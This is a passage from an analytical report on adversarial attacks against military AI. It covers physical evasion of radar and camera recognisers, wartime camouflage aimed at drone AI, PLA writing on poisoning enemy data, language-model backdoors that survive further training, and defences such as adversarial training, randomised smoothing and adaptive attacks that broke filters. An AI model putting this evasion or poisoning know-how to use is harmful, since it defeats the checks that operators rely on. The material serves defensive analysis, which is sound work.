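The evidence on radar is weaker. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, and it works at night and through smoke. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on such a system, and that every "physical" attack in the literature was a simulation. In its own simulation, four metal reflectors placed on and around a vehicle fooled a recognition model 69.1% of the time. The simulated attacker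 had full knowledge of the model but did not know the radar's viewing angle. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, April 2026) still describes its new attack as having potential for physical use. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) reports creating a false target on real hardware, but with a different kind of radar and with the object 23 centimetres from the sensor.

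RAND's simulation shows that a radar attack might not work for long. Adding a reflector to the middle of each vehicle reduced a detector's accuracy from 57 to 32 on a 100-point scale, but the detector scored 56 after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. A bright reflector also draws attention to the place the opponent wants to hide.

The RAND team expected a combination of sensors to stop most attacks, since a printed patch that misleads a camera does not affect radar. They did not test this, and their own case study shows that a system with several sensors can fail even when nobody is attacking it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a camera, radar and laser scanner killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded its record of her movement each time.

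### Simpler methods

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. These attacks are hard to design and deploy, and opponents can often use ordinary techniques that are cheaper, more practical and more effective.

The team measured this only for sound. A program that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings of Mandarin. A sophisticated attack, which adds static too faint to hear, cut its accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static cut it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. Even a 10% reduction in the sampling rate significantly lowered accuracy, and listeners could not hear the difference. The comparison slightly disadvantages the sophisticated attack, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software rather than programs that identify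 speakers. The team did not compare patches with camouflage nets and left decoys for later research, so its conclusion about those is based on judgement.

In Woo and Lee's tests on image files, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for the calculated one. An opponent with paint and no knowledge of the model might therefore get a good part of the effect. They report no outdoor results for a random pattern, so some of the success there may come from simply covering the roof.

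Another RAND experiment, on small image files, measured how much secrecy about the model helps the defender. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data still reduced it to 18%. But the attacker could change every pixel and had training pictures very similar to the defender's. Wang and colleagues' failed attacks on commercial cars are probably a better guide to what happens without those advantages.

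In the best-known military example, Marines fooled a robot without computing an attack. Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon analyst, describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA engineers spent six days with a group of Marines, training the robot to detect people. Business Insider reports that the robot then stood in the middle of a traffic circle while eight Marines tried to get close enough to touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. According to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), the Marines outwitted the robot easily.

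The engineers had trained the system on people walking, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, and a somersaulting Marine does not look like a person walking. This was a simple evasion attack, since any human sentry would have noticed Marines giggling inside a box. The story is an anecdote about one experimental system, told by a participant. The Marines had also spent six days with the robot, so they probably had a fair idea of what it had learned to look for, which an enemy would have to find out some other way.

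### What is known from recent wars

In 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine began painting supply trucks with black-and-white stripes. Experts quoted in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* believe the stripes are meant to confuse the AI on Ukrainian attack drones. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said the patterns would certainly affect a detector that had never seen them in training. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas thought the trick was more effective than many people realise, but expected any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine could retrain its models on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and Russia could then change the paint. Photographs already show a second design with swirls.

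This looks like a deliberate evasion attack on military AI, but Russia's aim is inferred and the experts did not measure the effect. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, confirmed only that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) notes that the paint makes a truck easier for a human pilot to spot and does nothing against thermal cameras. The original "dazzle" ships of the First World War had mixed results. German submarines attacked painted British ships slightly more often than unpainted ones (1.47% of sailings against 1.12%), but a smaller share of the painted ships that were hit sank.

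Other cases are harder to classify. In November 2026, Russian troops set up uniformed mannequins beside roads, with mock machine guns on pickup trucks. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports that they are probably meant to fool drones with machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work. A good mannequin would also fool a person, so it is an ordinary decoy that may also work on AI.

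Some wartime deception has nothing to do with AI models. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy launchers that Russian troops left in plain view, near much better hidden real ones, to mislead Ukrainian drone operators. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk because he knew the Russians were listening. Both armies have also faced jamming of satellite navigation and radio links, which is not an attack on a model either. An AI system led US forces to the brink of boarding a Chinese ship, but according to the published account, the cause was a mistake, not an enemy.

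Public reports are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen. An army that has found a way to hide from its enemy's AI has good reason to keep it secret, and the enemy may not know it has missed anything.

### Is this a new kind of weakness?

In a March 2026 study for the Atlantic Council, Dominika Kunertova argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability. She drew on published documents, expert interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, then developed scenarios. The experts thought an opponent would most likely blind sensors, spread misinformation to confuse algorithms, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. Of these, only the misinformation depends on how a model processes data. Kunertova ranks people as the most vulnerable element, ahead of data and algorithms, because they fall for phishing and manipulation, have biases, and may lose skills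 as machines take over their tasks. These are expert opinions that she did not test by attacking a system.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that an attacker who already has access to a network will often find it easier to hack the AI than to fool it mathematically. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

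Harvard's Belfer Center took the opposite view in 2019, arguing that physical objects could serve as cyber weapons for the first time. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign might be enough. Camouflage is much older than that, but the Belfer Center has a point that these failures differ from ordinary software flaws. An ordinary flaw usually sits in an identifiable piece of code, and correcting it stops the same trick from working again. A model that misses a striped truck may contain no programming error. Its developers can retrain it on stripes, as RAND did with reflectors, but it may still miss a truck with swirls.

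The Atlantic Council is largely right about how opponents will attack military AI, but less convincing about what goes wrong when they succeed. It ranks people as the weakest element, though this depends on the attack. People are the most likely to open a malicious email, but a drone pilot would see the striped truck at once, as would an analyst with time to look at the picture.

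## Why plan the defence while the system is being built?

Cardon argued in 2018 for planning the defence early because somebody was bound to find a counter. Three further arguments are that choices of data, sensors and design are hard to reverse, that a poisoned model may need retraining where ordinary software would need only a patch, and that commanders will not rely on a system they think an enemy can fool. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and weakest for the one about commanders. One objection to paying for this defence before the system works is that many attacks that succeed on image files fail against a real camera, and a simple decoy may do as well as a calculated pattern.

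### Do opponents adapt?

Chinese military writers have discussed attacks on AI openly since at least 2020. In May of that year, PLA Daily (2020), the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a commentary on the risks of using AI in war. It described breaking into and damaging a potential enemy's systems as normal in war, and added that algorithms built on big data were still vulnerable to poisoned data. A commentary in PLA Daily (2021) predicted that data deception would spread from people to machines, in peacetime as well as war. It gave the example of the 1944 Normandy landings. To hide their plan, the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and dropped two tonnes of bombs on Calais for every tonne they dropped on Normandy. A German analyst who counted flights and bombs would have predicted a landing at Calais,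 and a program using the same counts would have made the same prediction.

Both commentaries were mainly warnings to the writers' own side. By 2025, Chinese writers were also explaining how to attack. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a PLA Daily article from May 2025 that recommended hitting an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at once.

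| Target | Methods in the article |
|---|---|
| Data | Feed in junk or corrupted examples; use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat or vibration profile of another type |
| Algorithms | Craft inputs that exploit a model's weak spots or upset its reward signals, so that it wastes time on fruitless searches |
| Computing power | Strike data centres and links; flood the area with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's processors |

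Morris, Gao and Wei (*PLA Watch #5*, 2025) found a call for "anti-AI warfare" strategies in the same newspaper that month. In the South China Morning Post's *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics* (2025), Lyle Goldstein of Brown University thought the PLA was moving quickly in this direction.

In a Chinese exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, according to Defense One, the defenders used decoy guns and fake signatures of units and troops to deceive the attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting. The attackers fired at false targets and gave away their own positions, and the exercise staff ruled that they had lost more than half their fire units. These were ordinary decoys that might also have deceived human observers, so the exercise is better evidence of Chinese interest in countering AI than of special skill at it.

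The writing also has limits as evidence. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, most of them about faster strikes and better logistics. They found that many PLA decision-makers are beginning to worry about weaknesses that opponents could exploit. Some authors feared backdoors, or an enemy that would use fake signals, maps and videos to create a new fog of war. Wang and colleagues caution that journals may not reflect what PLA units do. The articles can show what Chinese officers consider worth attacking, but not whether China could get a poisoned picture into an American training set.

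American and Taiwanese publications also propose attacks on an opponent's AI. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published at West Point, argues that the United States should secretly poison its adversaries' AI data. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by 張 in Taiwan's navy journal, urges the navy to pollute the data of Chinese AI and lure it into mistakes. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* advises Washington to invest in deception and prepare to counter Chinese decision-support systems. Anyone who builds an important military AI system can expect someone to look for a way to mislead it, though an opponent has little reason to spend effort on a small experiment that never leaves its test range.

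### Which choices are hard to reverse?

An engineer can replace a model's parameters by loading a new file, but changing the sensors that supply its data takes much longer. Adding a thermal camera to a drone that has only an ordinary one increases its weight and power use, requires new training images and tests, and means refitting every drone already in service. A second sensor doesn't guarantee safety. Defense One reports that a Chinese company sells camouflage meant to hide a vehicle from radar, infrared and ordinary cameras together, and Chinascope summarises a Chinese article on false targets that would mislead radar, communications and guidance at the same time. But a force needs more than one kind of sensor to check their readings against each other.

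Records are easy to keep while a contractor is collecting data, but may be impossible to reconstruct five years later, when the contractor has merged the files and the staff have moved on. Some decisions about architecture are also easier to make during development, such as whether the system stores the raw image behind each detection and whether a crew can switch off the model and carry on working. If dozens of other programs already depend on the model's output, switching it off may stop them too.

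Armed forces are slow to undo decisions made while a system is being built. Legacy systems, isolated stores of data and slow procurement can keep new technology from delivering its benefits, according to RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of command and control. But some weaknesses in the model itself are easy to correct. When RAND researchers used reflectors to confuse a radar detector in simulation, retraining restored nearly all of its accuracy. The claim that these decisions are hard to undo is therefore strong for sensors, records and connections, but much weaker for the model's parameters.

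### Late fixes in electronic warfare and cyber security

The foil strips that British bombers dropped over Germany illustrate the danger of fixing a weakness late. German researchers had discovered that such strips could confuse radar, but their leaders restricted work on the effect for fear of giving the British the idea. The British also delayed using the strips, for fear of giving the Germans the idea. When Bomber Command used them over Hamburg in July 1943, German gun-laying and night-fighter radars could no longer pick out the bombers, and the raids destroyed much of the city.

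Germany then recovered surprisingly quickly. It changed its night-fighter tactics within weeks, modified its radars, and introduced a new airborne radar with a longer wavelength that the existing strips did not disturb. British losses rose again that winter. In July 1944 a German night fighter carrying the new radar landed in England by mistake, and the British soon learned to jam that radar too. Germany's fixes worked for a time, but they came too late for Hamburg because nobody had prepared a remedy for the weakness, even though it was known.

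This contest has continued with jamming in Ukraine. The Atlantic Council expects electronic warfare to become more important as NATO relies on AI for command, because software that combines reports from many places depends on the radio links that carry them.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. In another, developers had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test. The auditors concluded that adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in from the start.

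That one case may not be typical, and the auditors did not compare the lifetime costs of similar weapons secured early and late. But it agrees with the Defense Science Board's complaint two years earlier about large sums spent on patches. It also suggests that in peacetime, a known weakness that no enemy has yet used can wait behind other work for years. The foil strips don't show this risk, because a military in the middle of a war has a strong reason to repair its radar quickly.

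People disagree about how far the cyber precedent carries over to AI. Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) argues that existing security frameworks were not designed for the ways attackers can reach language models and autonomous systems, whereas the Atlantic Council sees no new kind of weakness. The disagreement matters less to the timing of defence than it seems to, because if AI resembles other software, the auditors' findings apply directly, and if it does not, a late fix will probably be harder.

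### Can developers repair a poisoned model?

A poisoned training example is harder to fix than an ordinary programming flaw, which a programmer can correct in the code. Training on the example slightly changes a great many of the model's parameters. Every clean example does the same, so there is no simple way to remove only the poisoned example's effect afterwards.

Developers can respond to poisoning without starting again. If the poison is in a collection of documents that a language model searches, deleting the poisoned document is enough. If they know the trigger, they can use software to reject inputs that contain it. They can also return to a version they saved before the poisoning, or train the model further on clean data. Further training is unreliable, though. It slowly weakened a backdoor in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted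 survived three more stages of training.

Full retraining sounds drastic, though the computing may be the easy part. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training a language model at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model of 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, about the largest that Souly and colleagues trained, that comes to

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

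A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would finish training the model in about 14 hours. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would take a hundred times as long, or about two months. Most image recognisers are far smaller than either model.

Finding the poison is harder. In that 13-billion-parameter model, it made up less than two millionths of the text. After retraining, the military also has to test the model again. A force that rents a commercial language model can do little of this itself and has to wait for the supplier. A poisoned model may indeed need retraining, but whether that takes days or years depends mostly on whether somebody kept the original data, a record of its sources and a clean earlier version.

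### Will commanders stop relying on it?

Armed forces have adopted AI widely, even though researchers had published ways to deceive it long before. The US military's Maven system, for example, has more than 100,000 users. This suggests that knowing about a weakness is not enough to deter commanders from using AI.

Chinese sources raise concerns about both too little trust in military AI and too much. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* reports that researchers from the joint staff of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, describe a "trust crisis" over AI. They blame the difficulty of seeing how AI reaches its decisions, and also mention a traditional military's resistance to change. PLA Daily warned in April 2025 that commanders would become dependent on the technology. According to Defense One, it proposed putting deception into simulations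 and war games so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice.

Commanders may well trust a military AI system until the first known deception, then lose that trust entirely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) draws on interviews, panel discussions and a table-top exercise about AI in nuclear command. Participants thought that poisoned data could lead to paralysis or unintended escalation. Attackers would also gain a "liar's dividend", because people who know that some of the data may be false will doubt the rest. An opponent might get part of this benefit merely by claiming to have poisoned a model. A commander who could not check the claim would have to either ignore it or switch the system off, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Commanders will probably rely on a system that an enemy can fool, and the better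 reason to plan the defence early is that they will need a way to decide when to stop relying on it.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

This kind of doubt is central to the study that RAND Europe published for the British Foreign Office on 29 September 2026. The study uses five scenarios to examine how attacks on AI in armed forces or critical national infrastructure might affect strategic stability. RAND's study of command and control, written for the same ministry, defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by force, for example by striking first.

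A study of attacks on AI found that systems that merely seem vulnerable could make British defence less credible to both allies and opponents. The researchers also expected attack methods to spread to groups outside government, which would make it harder to identify who was behind an attack. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, an attack on the conventional side could accidentally hit the nuclear side.

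The researchers also concluded that adversarial AI may shift the advantage to the attacker. One reason, according to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, is that attacking a system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training it. Homeland Security News Wire adds that more data makes a military AI system both more useful and more exposed. But Zhang and colleagues found in RAND's 2022 experiments on hiding objects that not every attack is easy. The two RAND studies are compatible, since the later one covers a much wider range of attacks. Its conclusion still needs the word "may", because scenarios can show how an attack would destabilise a crisis but not how often attackers would succeed.

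The difficulty of telling an attack from a malfunction rests on firmer ground, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose a recogniser misses 5% of vehicles on an ordinary day and 50% during an attack, and that an attack is under way on one day in a hundred. The recogniser misses a vehicle. The chance that an attack is the cause is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

After three misses, the same calculation gives 91%, but only if the misses are independent, and often they will not be. A recogniser that has never seen a certain vehicle in snow may miss it every time, with no enemy involved, and then three misses are hardly more evidence than one. Investigators need evidence from outside the model, such as a reading from another sensor or a stored image that a person can look at.

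RAND recommends recovery plans, fallback options, channels of communication with opponents, and reviews after serious incidents. The quality of a review depends on the records the system kept, so this diplomatic advice relies partly on what engineers decided to store.

### When does early defence pay?

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, helps to weigh these claims together. Let p be the chance that an enemy attacks the system during its service life, L the loss if the attack succeeds, and R the cost of the later fix. Without early defence, the expected cost is p × (L + R). An early defence costs C and stops a share e of attacks, so the expected cost becomes C + p × (1 − e) × (L + R). Early defence is the cheaper choice if

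C < p × e × (L + R)

If C = 10, L = 100 and R = 40, in any unit of cost, a defence that stops half of all attacks (e = 0.5) is worth its cost when p is above 10 / (0.5 × 140), or 14%. If it stops only a tenth (e = 0.1), p has to be above 71%. Over 20 years of service, those thresholds correspond to a yearly chance of attack of about 0.8% and 6%.

The result depends on e at least as much as on p. A serious threat, which people who argue for early defence usually emphasise, does not justify a defence that barely works. How well the available defences work has to be measured.

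The formula omits how the enemy might respond to a defence. A visible defence may deter an attack and so lower p, or it may lead the enemy to look for another way in. L is hard to estimate because the damage may spread further than the attacker intended. Homeland Security News Wire points out that poisoning data to mislead a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation. A single number cannot adequately represent lives lost. Still, the formula helps show what each objection to early defence would have to change.

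### Objections

Delay also leads to deaths, because soldiers who wait six months for a better-protected system spend those months without one, facing weapons that certainly work, to guard against an attack that may never come. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) credits AI in Ukraine and Iran with speeding up decisions and freeing people for more complex work. By contrast, EFF, the American digital rights group, urged armed forces to hold back from some uses of machine learning until people understood the attacks better and could defend against them. A country at war could hardly follow that advice in general. In the illustration, a delay that adds 20 to C brings it to 30. The break-even chance then rises from 14% to 43% for the better defence, and the weaker defence is never worthwhile.

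The objection is decisive against defences that delay a system people urgently need, but many of the measures that are hard to add later take little time. Recording where images came from, for example, need not delay anything. Haste can also harm people. War on the Rocks mentions an American strike on a school in Iran, allegedly based on out-of-date data, in which an algorithm reportedly picked the target and the people supervising it missed the error. No one has reported that an enemy deceived the system, but a way of checking old or doubtful data would help against both mistakes and attacks. It is not known whether delay or haste leads to more deaths overall, partly because armies seldom disclose successful attacks on their own AI.

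Early hardening may also protect against the wrong attack. A programme that spent its budget in 2018 on resisting printed patches, an attack RAND later found hard to carry out from a distance, might have had no money left to prepare for decoys. The European Leadership Network also warns that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that closing one weakness may widen others. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, found deep uncertainty about the effects of military AI in general and advised revising priorities as evidence improves. If the defence has a 40% chance of fitting the attack that comes, an effectiveness of 0.5 falls to 0.2, and the break-even chance rises to 36%.

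This is a good reason not to rely heavily on a single forecast, but a weaker argument against measures that don't depend on one. Stored images, a saved clean model and a way to operate without the AI are useful whether the enemy uses stripes, poisoned data or jamming. The PLA Daily article advises striking data, algorithms and computing power together, which makes a narrow defence look especially risky. A sensible programme might build in these general measures at the start and leave the specialised ones until it knows more about the enemy.

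The hardest objection to answer is that opponents will adapt to any defence, so a military may do better to field its system quickly, watch what the enemy does and retrain than to design defences in early. Germany's new radar restored its night defences. Ukraine can retrain its drones to recognise striped trucks, and Russia will then have to repaint them. Suppose that rapid updates cut the loss from 100 to 20 and the cost of a later fix from 40 to 5. Early defence would then be worthwhile only if the chance of attack were above 80%, even with e = 0.5.

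This argument is probably right for a drone that meets the enemy every day and is cheap to replace. It is much less convincing for a system that may face its first real test on the first day of a war, when there is no time to learn from failure. Updates also help only after someone has noticed the attack, and a backdoor has no visible effect until the enemy uses the trigger. Retraining on field data is also risky, because the enemy can stage what the sensors record.

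Rapid updating also needs preparation. Somebody has to own the training data, have the right to change the supplier's model, test the new version in days and load it onto machines at the front. If the contract leaves these out, the military may not be allowed to repair the system it has bought.

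## Which defences can be built into the model, and how strong are they?

Building defences in early is worthwhile only if they stop a fair share of attacks, and many built-in defences have stopped far fewer than their first tests suggested. Vassilev and colleagues single out three methods that have held up better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. These methods work mainly against small changes to the input, and they reduce accuracy, add computing time or both. In their usual form, they offer little protection against a large printed patch or a new disguise.

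### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to resist them. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to make the average error small on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could produce:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ max L( f(xᵢ + d; θ), yᵢ ) with no pixel of d larger than e

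The problem has two levels. The inner one, the maximum, is the evasion attack described earlier, and the outer one is ordinary training. A program works on them in turn:

1. It takes a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. It attacks each picture, using the model's current parameters, in several small steps that increase the error without exceeding the limit e.
3. It keeps the correct labels, so an altered tank still counts as a tank.
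4. It adjusts θ to reduce the error on the altered pictures.
5. It attacks the next batch from scratch, because step 4 has changed the parameters.

The attack in step 2 requires a lot of computing. Each small step takes about as much as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step attack makes training take about eleven times as long. A one-step attack would only double the time, but models become more resistant when trained against stronger attacks.

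The method also tends to reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and a recogniser that simply adds up weighted pixels shows why. Suppose a picture of a tank scores +1.5, where anything above zero means "tank". A hundred pixels around the gun barrel, with weights of size 0.05, contribute 1.0 of this. Another 9,900 pixels, with weights of size 0.01, contribute the remaining 0.5 through faint patterns. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.02 can lower the score by

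0.02 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.01 × 9,900) = 2.08

Almost all of that (1.98) comes from the faint patterns. If training removes their weights, the score falls to 1.0, but the attacker can now lower it by only 0.1. The recogniser is much harder to fool, but it loses some useful evidence. If a tree hides the barrel, for example, the model can no longer use the faint patterns, which might have been enough to identify the tank.

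*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same set of strong attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes. The table gives averages.

| Test pictures | Largest change per pixel | Models | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy lost |
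|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 255 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4 of 255 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares models with ordinarily trained ones of identical design. This was possible for all the ImageNet models but only 41 of the CIFAR-10 models and 10 of the CIFAR-100 models.

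The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data labels 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of clean pictures correctly, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Larger models and more training data help, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that accuracy under attack levels off near 90% on CIFAR-10, partly because some of the altered pictures also fool people. The 90% is presumably a projection, since the best measured score is about 75%.

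Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. On the ImageNet averages, an ordinary model would get about 81.6% of clean pictures right. Assume that it gets every attacked picture wrong, and let q be the share of pictures that the enemy has altered. The two models do equally well when

81.6 × (1 − q) = 73.1 × (1 − q) + 46.7 × q

which gives q ≈ 15%. If the enemy alters fewer pictures than that, the ordinary model gives more correct answers. If a mistake on an attacked picture does ten times as much harm as any other, the threshold drops to about 2%. Adversarial training therefore makes more sense for a system that mostly looks at things an enemy wants to hide than for one that sorts routine imagery.

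The calculation also depends on the enemy making the kind of change the model was trained on. RAND's radar detector recovered because the team knew to include reflectors when retraining it. Training it against faint changes to every pixel would not have prepared it for reflectors.

### Certified robustness

Adversarial training is tested against known attacks, and a better attack may lower the score. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a stated size alters the model's answer. Randomised smoothing can provide one even for large image classifiers:

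1. A program makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to each. The noise in every pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the noise level.
2. The model labels every copy.
3. The most common label becomes the answer.
4. From the votes, the program calculates p, a cautious estimate of the chance that a noisy copy receives the winning label.
5. It converts p into a radius R, the size of change that the guarantee covers.

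When there are only two possible labels, the conversion is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9, that point is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. For p = 0.5, the radius is zero and there is no guarantee.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the original picture, and the boundary between "tank" and "lorry" runs through it. If the boundary is flat and 90% of the cloud lies on the "tank" side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. To make "lorry" win, the attacker has to move the centre across the boundary, a change of at least 1.28σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that a flat boundary is the worst case for the defender, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape.

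The radius limits the total size of a change, which is found by squaring the change in each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of 0.0064 in every pixel, or about 1.6 of the 255 brightness steps. The earlier worked example needed a change of 0.02 in every pixel to hide a tank, which gives a total size of 2.0, about three times the radius. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows a change of less than half a brightness step in every colour value.

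A patch is far outside this limit. If it covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each by half the brightness range, its size is 0.5 × √400 = 10. Protecting against it at p = 0.9 would take a noise level of about 7.8, nearly eight times the full brightness range, and no model could recognise anything through that much noise.

A new disguise has the same effect, because camouflage netting or a cardboard box changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, although a person may still see that something is underneath. Changes that don't affect the object itself can also exceed the limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which shifts of hue and saturation reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, no better than guessing. The guarantee also covers only the stability of an answer, not its correctness, so if the model mistakes a tank for a lorry,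 smoothing may certify "lorry".

Smoothing also takes time. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100 copies show only that p is above about 93%, at 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 copies the radius is 1.6, so using a hundred times as many copies roughly doubles the guaranteed radius. An analyst may have time to classify 10,000 copies, but an active protection system facing a rocket does not.

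More noise gives a larger radius but makes pictures harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues labelled 49% of test pictures correctly with a guarantee against changes of size 0.5. Later researchers added a second model that removes the noise before the picture reaches an ordinary classifier, so developers no longer have to train the classifier on noisy images.

Formal verification analyses a network's arithmetic to prove that no change to the input within a given limit can alter the answer. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising, but it requires a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and can't handle every operation these networks use.

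### Why many other defences failed

Adding a defence to an existing model takes fewer resources than changing the model itself. A filter can blur or compress each picture to destroy an attacker's pattern, a detector can flag suspicious pictures, and an ensemble of several models can vote. Many published defences of these kinds did well at first but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

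A filter that rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels can get an excellent score as a defence even though some altered pictures would still fool the model. The usual attack calculates how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each pixel. After rounding, most tiny changes make no difference, so the calculation returns zero and doesn't show which way to change each pixel. An attacker who knows about the filter can do the calculation as if there were no rounding, then check the altered picture with the filter in place. Researchers used this kind of approximation to break several defences that had only made the usual calculation uninformative.

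Vassilev and colleagues also report that one team got past ten methods for detecting attacks and that another defeated 13 published defences. They advise designers to try to break their own defences, but this is difficult and slow, and designers have little to gain from succeeding. Many test only against existing attacks.

Detecting an attack is in theory about as hard as resisting it, even though a detector only has to raise an alarm. According to the 2024 edition of the NIST taxonomy, a detector that reliably caught every harmful change up to a certain size could be turned into a classifier that resists changes half that size. The conversion might take an impractical amount of computing, but because it is possible in principle, nobody should expect a reliable detector to be a simple way round the problem.

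A detector that catches only some attacks can still be useful if people look at what it flags. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images to evade the detector. The attackers had not used any of the sophisticated methods in the research literature.

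Attacks can transfer between the models in an ensemble, so the votes of models trained on similar pictures are not independent. A model that takes in several types of data can have the same problem. Researchers have fooled such models by altering only one type, even though the others were still accurate. Ensembles can, however, reduce how much accuracy a model loses on clean pictures when it is made robust. The robust CIFAR-10 model that came closest to the best ordinary one on clean pictures, 4.3 points behind, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

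Tests with adaptive attacks may be too pessimistic for military use, because an enemy may not know which filter a drone carries. A weak filter could delay such an enemy, but the protection may end when the enemy captures a drone. A buyer would do well to ask for two test results, one for an attacker who knows the defence and one for an attacker who doesn't, and to rely on the first when planning for a long war.

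### Poisoned data and backdoors

Adversarial training and smoothing, as described so far, protect a model that has learned from sound data. If the data may be poisoned, a developer can clean it before training by removing examples that look unusual. This works best when many examples are poisoned, but it has failed against backdoors in malware detectors when the attacker left the labels correct.

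After training, a developer can search for a trigger by calculating which small pattern would make the model put every picture in the same class. Most such searches assume a fixed pattern, so they may miss a trigger that changes its position or shape. Another method trains a second model to distinguish clean models from poisoned ones, but it needs thousands of example models.

Some defences guarantee that a limited number of poisoned training examples cannot change the result. In one, the developer divides the training examples into, say, 50 separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the one model that learned from it. If 35 models vote "tank" and 15 vote "lorry", the attacker has to change ten votes to produce a tie, so nine poisoned examples cannot alter the result. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the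 data.

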